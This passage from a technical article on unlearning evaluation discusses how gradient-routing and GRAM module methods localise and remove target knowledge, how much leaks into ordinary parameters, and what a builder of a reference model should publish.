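Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly unlabelled test stories would change each group of parameters. Spanish stories would change the reserved parameters much more than English stories would, while the two languages would change the ordinary parameters by similar amounts. They suggest that the direction of the changes may also matter, so the measurement supports absorption but doesn't fully explain the result.

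The leakage ratio measures how much Spanish still reached the ordinary parameters. It is the number of target tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much as this model learned, divided by the number of unlabelled target tokens in training. The model that learned as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000 has a ratio of 0.7%. A filtered model has a ratio of 100% by definition, because it trains normally on any target text the filter missed.

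With up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, the ratio stayed between 0.5% and 2% in the largest model. Smaller models leaked more. That is encouraging, but the models had only 8 million to 64 million parameters, and Spanish is easy to tell apart from English.

Roland and colleagues found a smaller advantage on more realistic text. Their method, GRAM, gives a model a separate removable module for each subject. In their experiment with half of the labels missing, the model with its modules removed did as well on the unwanted subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 60% of its training. With filtering, the figure was 85%. Some of the 60% is general language ability that no method should remove, but the result is still far above a leak of less than 1%.

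The missing labels were random in these experiments, but a filter's errors follow a pattern. If a classifier recognises journal articles and misses memoirs, the reserved parameters learn only from articles, and a memoir may not activate them enough for absorption to work. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses monitors with systematic blind spots, but it adds removable parts to an already pretrained model and targets unwanted behaviours rather than knowledge. A builder could test the memoir case by planting invented facts in memoirs and leaving them unlabelled.

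#### Why the result is not a never-trained model

Deleting the reserved parameters does not produce a model that never trained on the target. Target text that the labelling missed changes the ordinary parameters, as it does in a filtered model, though probably by less. Labelled text can change them too. In the bilingual experiment, Spanish stories also updated the token embeddings, which remain after deletion. In the GRAM experiment on web pages, code and papers, each batch of target text had a 50% chance of updating the core of the model as well as the module reserved for that text.

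Some of the removal may also be shallow. Shilov and colleagues compared their masked Wikipedia model with a narrow-filter model of similar general knowledge, and the masked model's loss on biology fell faster at the start of relearning. They take this as a sign that some biology was easier to recover than the rest.

A masked model is therefore best used alongside a filtered one. The two make partly different errors, so a conclusion that holds against both is more convincing. Their agreement is still limited evidence, because both models depend on the same labels.

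Unlike filtering, masking also provides two models from the same run, one before deletion and one after, with the same seed and order of training text. An evaluator could apply an unlearning method to the first and use the second as its reference, which would eliminate the differences between runs. However, it is difficult to get the first model to learn the target properly. With the default settings on Wikipedia, its biology knowledge before deletion only matched that of an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the computation. Looser settings raised this to 70%, but the model then retained more biology after deletion, equivalent to 12% of the computation compared with 5% for the narrow filter.

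One GRAM run can produce a series of references, because any combination of modules can be removed. Four modules give 16 combinations. The ophthalmology builder could use one module for human eye disease and another for veterinary articles, then remove either or both. Roland and colleagues compared one GRAM model with the five filtered models it could replace, and found that the filtered models took five times as much training compute. When they went from 4 to 20 modules, slightly more of the unwanted knowledge remained after removal. Anthropic, which worked on GRAM with the research company AE Studio, describes the results as preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

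### What to report with a reference model

Most users of a reference model can't afford to train another, so they depend on what the builder publishes. This table lists the information they need, with invented entries for the ophthalmology model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of the target | The full written specification, with its decisions on borderline documents |
| Filter recall, by tokens | 96% (95% interval 93% to 98%); specialist English 99.5%, everyday English 62%, German 5% |
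| Estimated missed text | 20 million tokens (10 million to 35 million) |
| Tests of the trained model | Cloze questions, fresh questions on arbitrary details, and relearning cost, each with the unfiltered model's result and a score for every part of the subject |
| Replacement data | No new documents; 1.05 passes over the filtered corpus to match the number of training tokens |
| Seeds | One run at full size; five runs of a smaller model, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points |
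| Range of verdicts | The unlearned model scores between 2 points below and 3 points above the four references |

The recall interval should include uncertainty about the labels as well as sampling error. This interval determines the range of estimates for missed text. If the corpus had 500 million tokens of target text, the filter would miss 35 million at 93% recall and 10 million at 98%. Builders should also release the filter, or at least let others run it on their own documents. O'Brien and colleagues released their training data and filtering code, so other researchers can look for types of missed text that the original tests did not cover.

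In the last row, the verdict changes with the reference. Averaging the four gaps would hide this disagreement. The evaluator should report that the test did not settle whether the target knowledge was gone, and say which filter produced each result. If the unlearned model had scored at least 3 points above all four references, by a margin larger than the sampling error, the evaluator could report that the model had probably kept target knowledge, even without knowing which reference was closest to the truth.
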